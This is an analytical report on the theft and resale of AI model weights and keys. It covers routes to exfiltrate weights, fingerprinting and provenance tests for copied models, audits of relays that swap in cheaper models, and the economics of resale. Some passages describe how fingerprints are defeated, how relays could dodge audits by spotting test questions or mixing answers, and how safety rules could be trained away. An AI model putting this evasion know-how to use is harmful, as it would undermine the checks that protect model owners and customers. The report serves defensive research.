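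A listing for a "new criminal model" is therefore poor evidence that somebody has stolen a model. The tool may instead use a stolen key to a commercial service, or involve no theft at all. Adding up the names on criminal forums would also count the same underlying model many times.

### Routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research institute RAND published in 2024, is the most thorough public study of how thieves could take model weights. It lists 38 ways of attacking the systems that hold the weights, in nine groups. These include stealing passwords, exploiting software flaws, bribing staff, tampering with suppliers and getting physical access to the machines.

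RAND also sorted attackers into five levels of ability, from amateurs to the most capable governments pursuing a top priority. Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders share the middle level, so a company could protect its weights well enough to keep out most criminals and still be vulnerable to a state.

Several of these routes have already been used. TeamPCP attacked suppliers by infecting tools that developers trusted, then used the developers' stolen passwords and tokens. A customer's employee leaked Miqu, which was a failure of trust more than of computer security. NovelAI lost its models in a break-in to its repositories, where the same intruder could apparently reach both code and models.

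A thief who gets onto a developer's computer usually still needs an account with permission to copy the weights and a way to move a very large file without setting off an alarm. At 100 megabits a second, the 5 gigabytes of Mistral's code would take under seven minutes to copy. A one-terabyte model, which is a plausible size for a large commercial system, would take about 22 hours. That is much longer than the three hours Mistral's infected packages were online, and it gives the model's owner a good chance of noticing.

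AI companies use this difference to protect their models. RAND recommended that they keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it had begun limiting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit barely affects engineers who work with the model in place, but it forces a thief to spend days copying the file or to take it out physically.

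TeamPCP's record is consistent with weights being harder to steal than code. The group got into the systems of employees at Mistral, OpenAI and GitHub within weeks, but there is no public evidence that it stole a commercial model. It may not have tried very hard, though. The group said it rushed to copy what it could at Mistral, and searching for the weights would have taken time it didn't have.

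Distillation lets some attackers imitate a model without breaking into the systems that protect it, and RAND counts it among the threats specific to AI. Google says that organised distillation campaigns against its models now occur regularly, that some have used more than 100 million prompts, and that the attackers used stolen credentials to help hide their activity. An imitation may be enough for a company that wants to catch up with a competitor, and it would then pay a thief less for the real weights.

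### Why a sale could stay hidden

None of these cases includes a confirmed criminal sale of a leading AI company's weights. This is fairly good evidence that nobody has sold a leading model widely, but weaker evidence that nobody has sold one to a few buyers. If someone had sold the weights of a current Claude or GPT model to dozens of people, one of them would probably have posted the file or boasted about it. LLaMA leaked to the public about a week after Meta began to distribute it, and miqu attracted attention within days.

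The absence of public reports is much weaker evidence against a private sale. A careful buyer, such as a company or an intelligence agency, would have good reason to keep the model off the internet, and the thief might never advertise it on a forum. The developer might not have noticed the copying, or might have told only the police, so public reports would look the same whether there had been no private sales or two.

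Private deals can come to light through an arrest, a defector or a seized computer. The Australian police said in August that they were still examining a large amount of data seized in the TeamPCP investigation and had not ruled out more arrests. Messages and payment records in that data could show whether anyone bought Mistral's or GitHub's code, which can't be determined from the forum posts.

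## Tests of whether a copied model can be recognised

A stolen model may turn up behind somebody else's paid service or on a seized computer. Its owner then has to show that it is a copy, not a similar model that another company trained independently. An owner can prepare by planting secret answers in the model before anyone steals it. Without them, the owner has to compare the suspect model's weights or answers with the original's. Customers of resale gateways have a related problem, because they can't see which model is answering them.

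### Planting secret answers

A planted fingerprint is a set of secret prompts to which the model gives unusual answers that its owner chose in advance. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) gave the first method for planting one in models that generate text. Its prompts were random strings, which look nothing like what customers type, so anyone running a stolen copy could block them.

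Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used ordinary questions instead. A language model writes the questions, and the owner picks an answer to each that makes sense but that the model being fingerprinted would rarely give, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany. The owner then briefly trains the model on these pairs, mixing in ordinary text and keeping the weights close to their original values to preserve its other abilities. To test a suspect service, the owner asks the secret questions and counts how often it gives the secret answers. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 pairs in a version of Meta's Llama with eight billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark scores.

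A model without the fingerprint will sometimes give a secret answer by luck. Nasery and colleagues limit this by picking each answer at random from *k* unusual candidates, so that an unrelated model should give the right one at most once in *k* tries. If the owner planted *M* pairs and claims the model when more than *m* of them match, then

chance of a false match ≤ exp(−2 × (*m* − *M*/*k*)² / *M*)

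where exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. *M*/*k* is the most matches that luck would produce on average, and *m* has to be larger than that.

Suppose *k* is 3 and the owner plants ten pairs, claiming the model if more than eight match. Luck would produce about 3.3 matches on average, and by the formula, the chance of a false claim is at most 1.3%. This limit is cautious, since the exact chance is about 1 in 2,800. With 100 pairs and a threshold of 60, the formula gives a limit below one in a million. An owner with many pairs can therefore lose some and still recognise the model. When Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs and trained the model further on other data, 77% survived, or about 790 matches. Luck would produce at most about 341 on average.

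The calculation assumes that the owner is honest. A dishonest owner could question a stranger's model, note its answers and present them as a secret fingerprint. *Hey, That's My Model!* (2024) describes a method, Chain & Hash, that makes this harder. It chooses the answer to each question with a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can easily steer. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), Hong, Peng and colleagues suggest that owners also register the secret with a timestamping service before releasing the model.

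*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) tested a version of Chain & Hash with ten questions and 256 possible answers to each. Two matches were enough to claim a model. An unrelated model that chose answers at random would pass about once in 1,500 tries. That rate may be acceptable for checking one suspect, but an owner who checked all 80,000 relays that Team Cymru counted would wrongly accuse about 54 of them. Requiring three matches would bring the expected number below one.

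An owner can also find out whose copy of a model leaked by giving each recipient a copy with different secret answers. Recipients who compared their copies could notice the differences, so Nasery and colleagues assign each question-answer pair to a random selection of copies. In their simulations with 2,048 copies and three recipients working together, about 500 pairs per copy were enough to identify one of the three almost every time. This would help with a leak by a customer, as with Mistral's "miqu", but it would help with a theft from the developer's own computers only if the developer had fingerprinted the files stored there.

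### Survival after changes

People who run a copied model often change it for ordinary reasons, and any of these changes can damage a fingerprint. They train the model further on their own data, remove less important weights ("pruning"), store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or combine them with another model's weights ("merging").

Hong and colleagues compared their method, SimPrint, with five earlier ones on three small open-weight models. SimPrint uses 192 questions that each have two acceptable answers, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The model's answers together spell out the owner's code, with enough repetition that the owner can still read it when some answers change. The table gives average success rates, in percent, across the three models for SimPrint and four of the earlier methods.

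| Method | Unchanged | Further training | Pruning | 4-bit compression | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 62 | 57 | 61 | 62 | 2 |
| CTCC | 87 | 49 | 76 | 80 | 40 |
| Conditioned watermark | 100 | 89 | 83 | 100 | 0 |
| SimPrint | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

*CTCC* (2025) spreads the secret over several turns of a conversation. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses a watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words when it writes about certain topics.

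The older methods may be better than this table suggests. Scalable Fingerprinting averages only 62% on unchanged models because it scored 10% on one of them, Qwen3-8B, although its inventors reported good results across several model families. The fifth earlier method, iSeal, scored only 10% on an unchanged Llama 3. Researchers usually set up their own method more carefully than their competitors', and the low scores on unchanged models suggest that this happened here.

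The results for compression also conflict. Hong and colleagues found that 4-bit storage erased Instructional Fingerprinting from all three models, while *CTCC* found that compression barely affected it. Other papers also report nearly perfect scores for their own methods. *FPEdit* (2025) reports an average of 98.25% after full further training and 99.58% after training that changes fewer weights.

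Merging does the most consistent damage to the earlier methods. *KinGuard* (2026) merged a fingerprinted Llama 2 with a model specialised in mathematics, and the fingerprints from both Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash quickly disappeared, while its own method stayed close to 100%. Merging normally needs a second model descended from the same original, which thieves can easily find only if the original is public. If every copy of a commercial model carried the fingerprint, a thief would have no version without it to use in a merge, so these results probably matter more for open-weight models than for stolen ones.

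The experiments mostly use models with 3 to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial systems have. They also mostly test changes that users might make without trying to hide anything. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a host trying to avoid recognition, and defeated ten published methods while keeping the model useful to customers. SimPrint came out a year later and was not among the ten, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would work against a thief determined to avoid recognition.

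Copied models have been recognised without a secret planted in them beforehand. Llama3-V, a model released in 2024, turned out to be an uncredited derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Its developers withdrew it after members of the public compared the two models' answers.

### Comparing models without a planted secret

Training starts from random weights, and the finished model keeps traces of them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses these traces to check whether two models share a starting point. The test generates altered copies of one model that would be as likely as the original if the two models were unrelated, then measures how closely the original and each copy resemble the other model. If the models were unrelated, the original would have a 1 in 100 chance of resembling the other model more than all of 99 altered copies do. The test identified every related pair among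 the 210 pairs formed from 21 open-weight models, and it still worked when one of the models had been trained much further.

This test needs both sets of weights. Other methods that look inside the models measure how similarly they process the same text. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of almost identical prompts and recorded how the change affected which words each model drew on. With 60 such probes, related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22, on a scale where 1 means identical behaviour.

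Some older comparison methods are less dependable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that pruning Llama 2 reduced one method's similarity score almost to zero and another's to below 0.58. The paper's own method still scored close to 1 after further training. *SELF* (2025) found that when a comparison depends on the input text, a dishonest claimant who chooses that text can make unrelated models look alike. As with planted answers, the evidence is stronger if the tester has to commit to the inputs beforehand.

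A weight comparison also can't identify a distilled model, which can start from its own random weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. Models tend to memorise text better when it appears late in training, so a developer who knows the order of its own training data can look for the same pattern in the suspect's output. The test gives exact odds of a false match, but it requires either a very large amount of output or retraining several models for comparison. Usually only the developer can run it, because few companies disclose their training data.

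### Does a reseller deliver the advertised model?

A gateway operator can save money by sending requests for an expensive model to a cheap one. The operator also controls the model name returned with the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest operator could send only some requests to the cheap model, or recognise test questions and treat them differently.

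In the best-known audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues searched the code behind published research and found 17 unofficial services, which 187 papers had used. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three of the most popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (combinations of a service and a model). They used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

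The true share of substitutions is probably lower. In a trial on endpoints that Zhang and colleagues had set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing test, reports that LLMmap raised false alarms in 5 of 16 trials. At that rate, LLMmap would flag seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints.

Some individual results are also reason for doubt. Two endpoints, sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, matched the more expensive GPT-4o and GPT-5. A reseller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model than it advertises. At two services, endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small should do far worse.

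There is more convincing evidence from two services that sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but seemed to deliver its ordinary chat model. At one of them, the score on the same competition fell by 39 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions averaged 37%, against 84% from Google directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money.

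Fang and colleagues also ran the statistical test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares samples of answers from two sources and estimates whether both could come from the same model with the same settings. The test found a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. But a reseller that adds its own instructions to each request can fail the test while delivering the right model. When the researchers varied such settings, the test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials.

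The KBF test uses obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The tester asks the official model for numbers, such as dates or quantities, and keeps the questions to which it always gives the same answer, even a wrong one. Other models tend to get different numbers wrong. The tester then puts these questions to the reseller and counts the answers that differ from the official model's.

KBF tolerates some disagreement because the official model sometimes contradicts itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed with its own earlier answers on three of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Three disagreements are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so KBF allows for a true rate of a little over 4% and flags a reseller only if its disagreements would be unlikely at that rate. One platform disagreed on 44% of the questions, and another passed with 5.4%. In trials with known models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions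 in which the substitute came from the same or a cheaper price range, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. On six resale platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of them for Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold.

Wu and colleagues adapted this idea for their November 2026 study of 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed, then compared the relays' accuracy with the official model's.

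| Study | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 services | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints at 6 platforms | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 endpoints at 20 relays | 14 (39%) |
| Wu and colleagues, 11 to 18 days later | 35 endpoints at 19 relays | 11 (31%) |

None of the studies chose its services at random, so these percentages don't measure how much of the whole market cheats. A service can also be flagged for innocent reasons. One relay in Wu's study seemed to wrap requests in a coding assistant's instructions, which can change the answers, and another was no longer flagged when the researchers left out questions that the model had refused. The largest gaps are harder to explain this way. One relay's Claude Opus 5 got 41% of the questions right, against 100% for the official version, and did about as badly in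 the second round.

Nine relays failed Wu and colleagues' first round of tests, and six of those failed again in the second. Two relays that passed the first round failed the second, so a buyer can't rely on one check. In the first round, seven of the ten cheap relays failed, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern on seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive one on one. Price made no difference in Zhang's study, but that covered only three services.

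Mixing is the hardest kind of substitution to catch. In Wu's simulations, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna triggered the test only 4% of the time, while replacing half triggered it 78% of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting low rates of mixing with few questions by looking for single answers that would be very strange coming from the advertised model, rather than a shift in the average. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) needed 250 requests per check and detected most complete swaps among 16 models, but changes in settings alone could make an honest service fail.

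Some relays also report more text than the customer sent. For one short question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the three, and that relay had charged for the extra tokens. This would support Qian's suspicion that operators inflate usage on purpose, although the relay may really have added thousands of tokens of hidden instructions.

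These audits provide little evidence about theft. A gateway running on stolen Claude keys could pass every test because it delivers the real Claude, and one that answers with a small open-weight model may need no stolen keys. The more relays substitute other models, the fewer stolen accounts they need.

### Copies that run in private

All of these tests require querying the suspect model or examining its files. Scalable Fingerprinting, for example, assumes that whoever holds the copy offers it to the public. If a thief sells access through a website, the model's owner can sign up and ask the secret questions. The owner still has to know which of many thousands of services to check, so a widely used copy is more likely to be noticed.

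If a buyer runs a stolen model privately on their own computers, the owner cannot query it. A company could use the model to write its software, or an intelligence agency could use it to read intercepted messages, without any outsider querying it. Even a perfect fingerprint would then go undetected until somebody with access shared the file or let the owner query the model.

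## One buyer or many

An owner can test a suspected copy of a model only after learning that it exists. A thief who sells copies to fifty people is much more likely to be discovered than one who sells to a single careful buyer, but by the time the owner finds out, it may be impossible to recover all the copies.

Someone who steals an AI model can sell it many times, because copying the file costs almost nothing and the thief keeps the original. A car thief can sell the car only once, and the owner gets it back if police find it. The developer of a stolen model can't revoke the copies, so each one works until its holder deletes it or police destroy it.

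### A simple calculation

Suppose a thief sells copies of a stolen model to *n* buyers. Each buyer has a 2% chance of using it to do serious harm that they couldn't otherwise have done. Each sale has a 5% chance of alerting the developer or the police. Once alerted, investigators have a 90% chance of finding and destroying any one buyer's copy. These figures are examples, because nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that the buyers are alike, act independently and don't pass the file on.

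Nobody does harm only if all *n* buyers refrain, and the chance of that is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The other chances work in the same way:

chance that at least one buyer does serious harm = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

chance that somebody notices at least one sale = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

chance of recovering every buyer's copy = 0.9ⁿ

| Buyers | At least one does serious harm | Somebody notices at least one sale | Investigators recover every copy |
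|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 59% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 0.5% |

With fifty buyers, on average one does serious harm, and there is a 26% chance that two or more do. A private sale to a single buyer leads to serious harm one time in fifty.

The higher chance of discovery makes the seller more likely to go to prison, but it does little to contain the model. If the thief sells the copies one at a time, the first sale anybody notices will, on average, be the twentieth. Even if police arrest the thief that day, twenty copies are already in circulation, and the chance of recovering them all is 12%. To have an even chance of recovering all of fifty copies, investigators would need a 98.6% chance of recovering each one.

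A 90% success rate for each copy is probably optimistic, because investigators can seize a buyer's computer but can't easily prove that the buyer has no backup. After a private sale, they also have to find the thief's own copy, and the chance of recovering both at that rate is 81%.

### Onward resale

Buyers can copy the file as easily as the thief can. Let *R* be the average number of new people to whom each holder passes it. One buyer then supplies *R* people, who together supply *R*² more, and so on. If *R* is below one, the average number of holders for each original buyer is

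1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

This comes to 2 when *R* is 0.5 and to 10 when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is one or more, the sum has no limit, and the file spreads until everyone who wants it has a copy. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections.

Below that threshold, resale raises the risk from both kinds of sale. If *R* is 0.5 and the number of people each holder supplies follows a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of serious harm rises from 2% to about 4% with one original buyer, and from 64% to about 86% with fifty.

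Just above the threshold, the number of original buyers matters even more. If *R* is 1.1, a chain that starts with one buyer still has an 82% chance of dying out, because the first few holders may happen to pass on nothing. With fifty buyers, the chance that all fifty chains die out is about 1 in 16,000.

A single holder who shares the file widely can also raise the average. If 99 out of 100 holders keep the file to themselves and the other posts it where 1,000 people download it, *R* is 10. Meta's LLaMA spread in much this way. If each holder has a 1% chance of publishing the file, the risk of public release is 1% after a sale to one buyer and nearly 40% after a sale to fifty.

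### When buyers behave alike

Buyers' chances of doing harm may not be independent, because they all depend partly on what the stolen model can do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough to help with a serious attack. If it is, each buyer independently has a 20% chance of carrying one out, and if it isn't, nobody does. Each buyer's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of fifty buyers carries out an attack is about 10%, compared with about 64% if their 2% chances were independent.

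| Chance that the model is good enough | Each buyer's chance of harm if it is | Harm from one buyer | Harm from at least one of fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 64% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 44% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 2% |

In the bottom row, selling to fifty people is no more likely to cause harm than selling to one, but if harm does occur, all fifty cause it at once. Every row averages one harmful buyer out of fifty, so when buyers behave alike, harm is less likely but larger when it occurs. The bottom row would therefore do little to reassure governments that worry most about the worst outcomes.

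Recovery of different copies can also depend on a shared cause. If police seize a seller's computer and find a complete customer list, they may reach most of the buyers within days. A 50% chance of getting such a list could put their chance of recovering every copy far above 0.5%. The chance of full recovery could also be zero if several buyers live in a country that won't cooperate.

### Why exclusivity is hard to sell

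A buyer can avoid some of these problems by paying the seller not to sell to anyone else, but the seller can do so anyway without the buyer finding out. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) works out how this affects the price of information that anyone can copy.

Their simplest example has one seller and two buyers, each of whom values the information at 1. Pairs of traders meet at random and split the gain from any deal equally. If the buyers can't resell, each pays ½. If they can, the first buyer becomes a competitor of the seller, and the second buyer can wait for whichever of them offers a better price. The formula for what the second buyer pays reduces to

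price = 1 / (2 + *λ*/*r*)

where *λ* is how often each pair gets a chance to trade and *r* is how much the traders lose by waiting. If chances to trade are rare, the price stays close to ½. If *λ*/*r* is 100, it is about 1% of what the information is worth to the buyer.

Buyers who foresee this have no reason to buy first. If the seller will sell to anyone, even the first price falls almost to zero. The seller's best strategy is to refuse everyone except one chosen buyer until that buyer has paid ½. Later sales bring in almost nothing, so with fifty buyers the seller earns about a fiftieth of what a resale ban would allow.

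A thief who wants money has good reason to look for one rich buyer first. An open sale is more likely after that fails or when an early buyer starts reselling. TeamPCP fit this pattern when it promised, in its listings for Mistral's and GitHub's code, to sell to only one buyer. A member of the group told Yalon, in *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, that the GitHub sale was "first come, first served" and that the group wanted money as quickly as possible. A seller in that much of a hurry has little reason to keep the sale exclusive after being paid.

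Ali and colleagues found one way for a seller to do better. The seller first sells worthless tokens, one fewer than there are buyers, and releases no information until all the tokens are sold. The buyer without a token then has to pay full price to get the information first, and the token holders get it afterwards for almost nothing. Each buyer pays for a token to avoid being the one left without. A thief could imitate this by collecting deposits from fifty people before sending anyone the file, but only if they trust an anonymous criminal to have the file and deliver it.

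Anyone selling information has trouble proving it is real, because showing it to the buyer means handing it over. Proof is easier with a stolen model, because the buyer can ask it questions without receiving the weights. But a fraudster could use a stolen key to forward those questions to the real commercial service, and the answers would look genuine.

The analysis leaves out buyers who care whether anyone else has the information. A company or spy agency that wants an advantage over its rivals has a reason not to resell the model. Its main worry is that the seller will sell it to someone else. The buyer could pay in instalments and stop if the model appeared in public, but it would probably never learn of a second private sale.

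### Stolen keys

With a stolen key, by contrast, each extra buyer leads to earlier cancellation. If a company spends $50,000 a month on AI and each buyer of its key uses $500 worth, one buyer adds 1% to the bill and fifty add 50%. When the company cancels the key, all fifty lose access at once.

A seller of keys therefore has a reason to limit the number of buyers for each key, or to spread customers over a pool of keys as the gateways do. A seller of weights has no reason to limit buyers except to keep the price up, since wide circulation doesn't reduce what each holder can do with the file.

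The TeamPCP member told Yalon that the group prioritises large organisations and credentials that are about to expire. He said that if companies revoked credentials on a large scale, the group would find another way in. The trade in keys depends on new thefts, while one theft of weights could supply buyers for years.

### A private sale that spread

No public case shows what happens after a criminal privately sells a leading AI model, but there is a well-documented case involving exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. Peter Williams was a manager at Trenchant, which makes hacking tools exclusively for the US government and its allies. He stole at least eight of the company's secrets and sold them to a Russian broker between 2022 and 2025, according to court documents described in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025). The contracts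 promised more than $4 million in total, and he received at least $1.3 million.

The broker paid Williams an initial sum after checking that the exploit worked, and promised more if it kept working. An exploit can stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, which is more likely if the exploit is widely used. The instalments therefore gave Williams a financial reason not to sell it to others.

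They did nothing to restrain the buyer, whose business was resale. Williams later recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold, yet he sold the Russians at least one more tool. The US Treasury says that the Russian broker sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Williams's lawyer said that Williams had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm", according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, but Williams had no control over who got them next.

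Trenchant learned of the leak in October 2024, two and a half years after Williams first contacted the broker. The company confirmed that a broker outside the US was selling a component of one of its products. Resale apparently exposed the theft, as the calculation above would suggest, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

### From spies to thieves

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of 23 iPhone exploits through at least three users in one year. In February 2025, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it against visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency.

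Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company iVerify called the case the first observed mass attack on iPhones. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) notes that two former employees of Trenchant's parent company told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. If the kit came from Williams's sales, a sale to one buyer led to mass crime, but that link is speculation.

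The comparison with AI models fails because software companies can repair flaws, but no update can stop a stolen model from working. Apple fixed one of the main flaws the kit exploits in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit, and the kit doesn't work on the latest version of the iPhone's software. The exploit stops working on each phone once its owner installs the update.

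The best-known leaked exploit, EternalBlue, spread without a successful sale. The US National Security Agency had built it to break into Windows computers. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction the agency's tools, then asked the public to fund their release, and raised very little either way. The group published EternalBlue for free in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers. A failed sale can therefore do more harm than a successful private one, which is a reason to take TeamPCP's threats to publish seriously.

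### The Khan network

The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a smuggling network that helped equip the nuclear weapons programmes of Libya, Iran and North Korea, according to Albright (2006). The network offered goods ranging from weapon designs to entire factories of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) explains that Khan offered buyers a warhead design partly as an incentive to buy the more expensive centrifuges. This is consistent with the economics of information, since a customer can copy a drawing but has to keep paying for machinery.

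China gave bomb design information to Pakistan in the 1980s, and Khan then sold it to Libya, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

Libya obtained plans for a nuclear bomb but never built one. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, dates Libya's first meeting with Khan to 1984. Libya eventually ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but received none of the rotating parts. By the end of 2003, it said it had enriched no uranium. It had received weapon design documents about two years earlier, but the IAEA concluded that it couldn't make the components.

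Investigators could also intercept the machinery. In 2003, authorities seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya at the Italian port of Taranto, which forced Libya to admit to its nuclear programme, according to Dawn.

The network's files were much harder to contain. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized encrypted computer files from the Tinners, a family of engineers who worked with Khan, and found designs for smaller and more advanced warheads than the one in Libya. A senior IAEA official asked Albright how authorities could recover the designs without knowing who had them. The IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread.

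A stolen AI model is much more like the Tinners' files than the centrifuges. Its buyer needs machinery to run it, but anyone can rent that machinery. Khan's known customers were also governments that could spend years on a project, while a criminal could have a stolen model running within days. Libya's failure is therefore weak evidence that buyers of a stolen model would fail too.

### Objections to counting buyers

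A single government could do more harm than fifty criminals. If fifty criminal buyers each have a 2% chance of doing harm, one of them will do so on average. A state agency with a 50% chance of doing twice as much harm would be just as dangerous, and with its staff and money it might do far worse. Counting buyers is therefore useful only for comparing groups of similar people.

But an intelligence agency can also buy a copy in an open sale under a false name, so the fifty buyers may include the one that matters most. A private sale to a state is worse only if the state would not have joined an open one, perhaps because it wanted a model that its rivals didn't have. In that case the state has a reason to guard its copy, which keeps *R* low. The danger is then concentrated in one place, where diplomats and spies have at least a chance of influencing it.

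Many criminals could afford the chips to run a large model, which weakens another objection, that few buyers could run one. RAND (2024) says that a thief needs computing power and knowledge of the model's structure as well as the weights, though the thief may be able to work out the structure from the weights. It expected the largest models to take up terabytes of storage. Nvidia's H200 chip, which companies use to run such models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least eight. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, eight cost $576 a day. An intruder in a victim's cloud account wouldn't have to pay that.

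If only ten of the fifty buyers could run the model, the chance of serious harm would fall from 64% to 18%. The other forty could still sell their copies, rent chips later or wait for someone to make a smaller version. Buyers with enough money and skill to run a large model may also be more dangerous than the rest, in which case 18% is too low.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle to running a stolen model as a business. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a state like Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the scale. That is convincing for a public chatbot service, but a hacker who wants to attack twenty companies doesn't have to undercut OpenAI, and would gain from being able to train away the model's safety rules.

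The final objection is that developers of open-weight models are only months behind, so the theft adds harm only until anyone can download an equally good model. Suppose that each buyer's 2% chance of doing harm is spread evenly over two years and that open-weight models catch up after six months. The theft then adds a risk of 0.5% with one buyer and about 22% with fifty. Both figures are much lower than before, but the open sale is still far riskier.

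Banerjee suggests in a post that other states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts that the weights have much financial value when open-weight models are so close behind. Banerjee, who says the post was written hastily, makes an exception for models that a developer uses internally and hasn't yet released, particularly if they speed up AI research. Six months with such a model might be enough for a government. Among ordinary criminals, a low price makes theft less profitable but lets more people afford a copy.

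### Responses to each kind of sale

A developer that learns of one sale usually doesn't know whether there were others, but the example figures suggest it should assume there were. If private sales and open sales to fifty buyers are equally common, somebody notices 5% of the private ones and 92% of the open ones, so about 95% of the known cases are open sales. Even if private sales are ten times as common, open sales make up about 65% of the known cases.

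| Situation | First response | What it can achieve | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, any number of buyers | Cancel the key | Ends everyone's access at once | The thief can steal another |
| Model on offer but not yet sold | Pose as a buyer, identify and arrest the seller | May prevent any sale | Copies made before the arrest |
| Model sold to one buyer | Investigate quietly, then arrest or sanction those involved | May prevent resale | The buyer's copy, if it is out of reach |
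| Model sold to many buyers | Warn the public, remove public copies, strengthen likely targets | Slows the spread and limits the damage | Most of the copies |

After a private sale, secrecy can help investigators, because a public announcement would warn the buyer to hide the file or move it abroad. Private deals also tend to leave good evidence, because parties who don't trust each other want their terms in writing. Williams signed a separate contract for each tool, though under a false name.

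The US government punished both the seller and the broker heavily in that case. Williams received 87 months in prison in February 2026 and had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. On the same day, the government sanctioned the Russian broker, whom it couldn't arrest, in the first use of a law against foreign theft of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*. Such penalties may discourage other thieves and brokers, but they don't recover the stolen code. Williams admitted that the theft cost his employer $35 million.

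After an open sale, secrecy mainly hurts the people buyers might attack. When Google found the iPhone kit on scam sites, it published technical details, added the sites to its Safe Browsing blocklist, and urged people to update their phones. Nobody can patch a stolen model, but its developer could use its own copy to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the makers before the buyers find them. It could also use fingerprints to identify public services that run the model and ask their hosting companies to shut them down.

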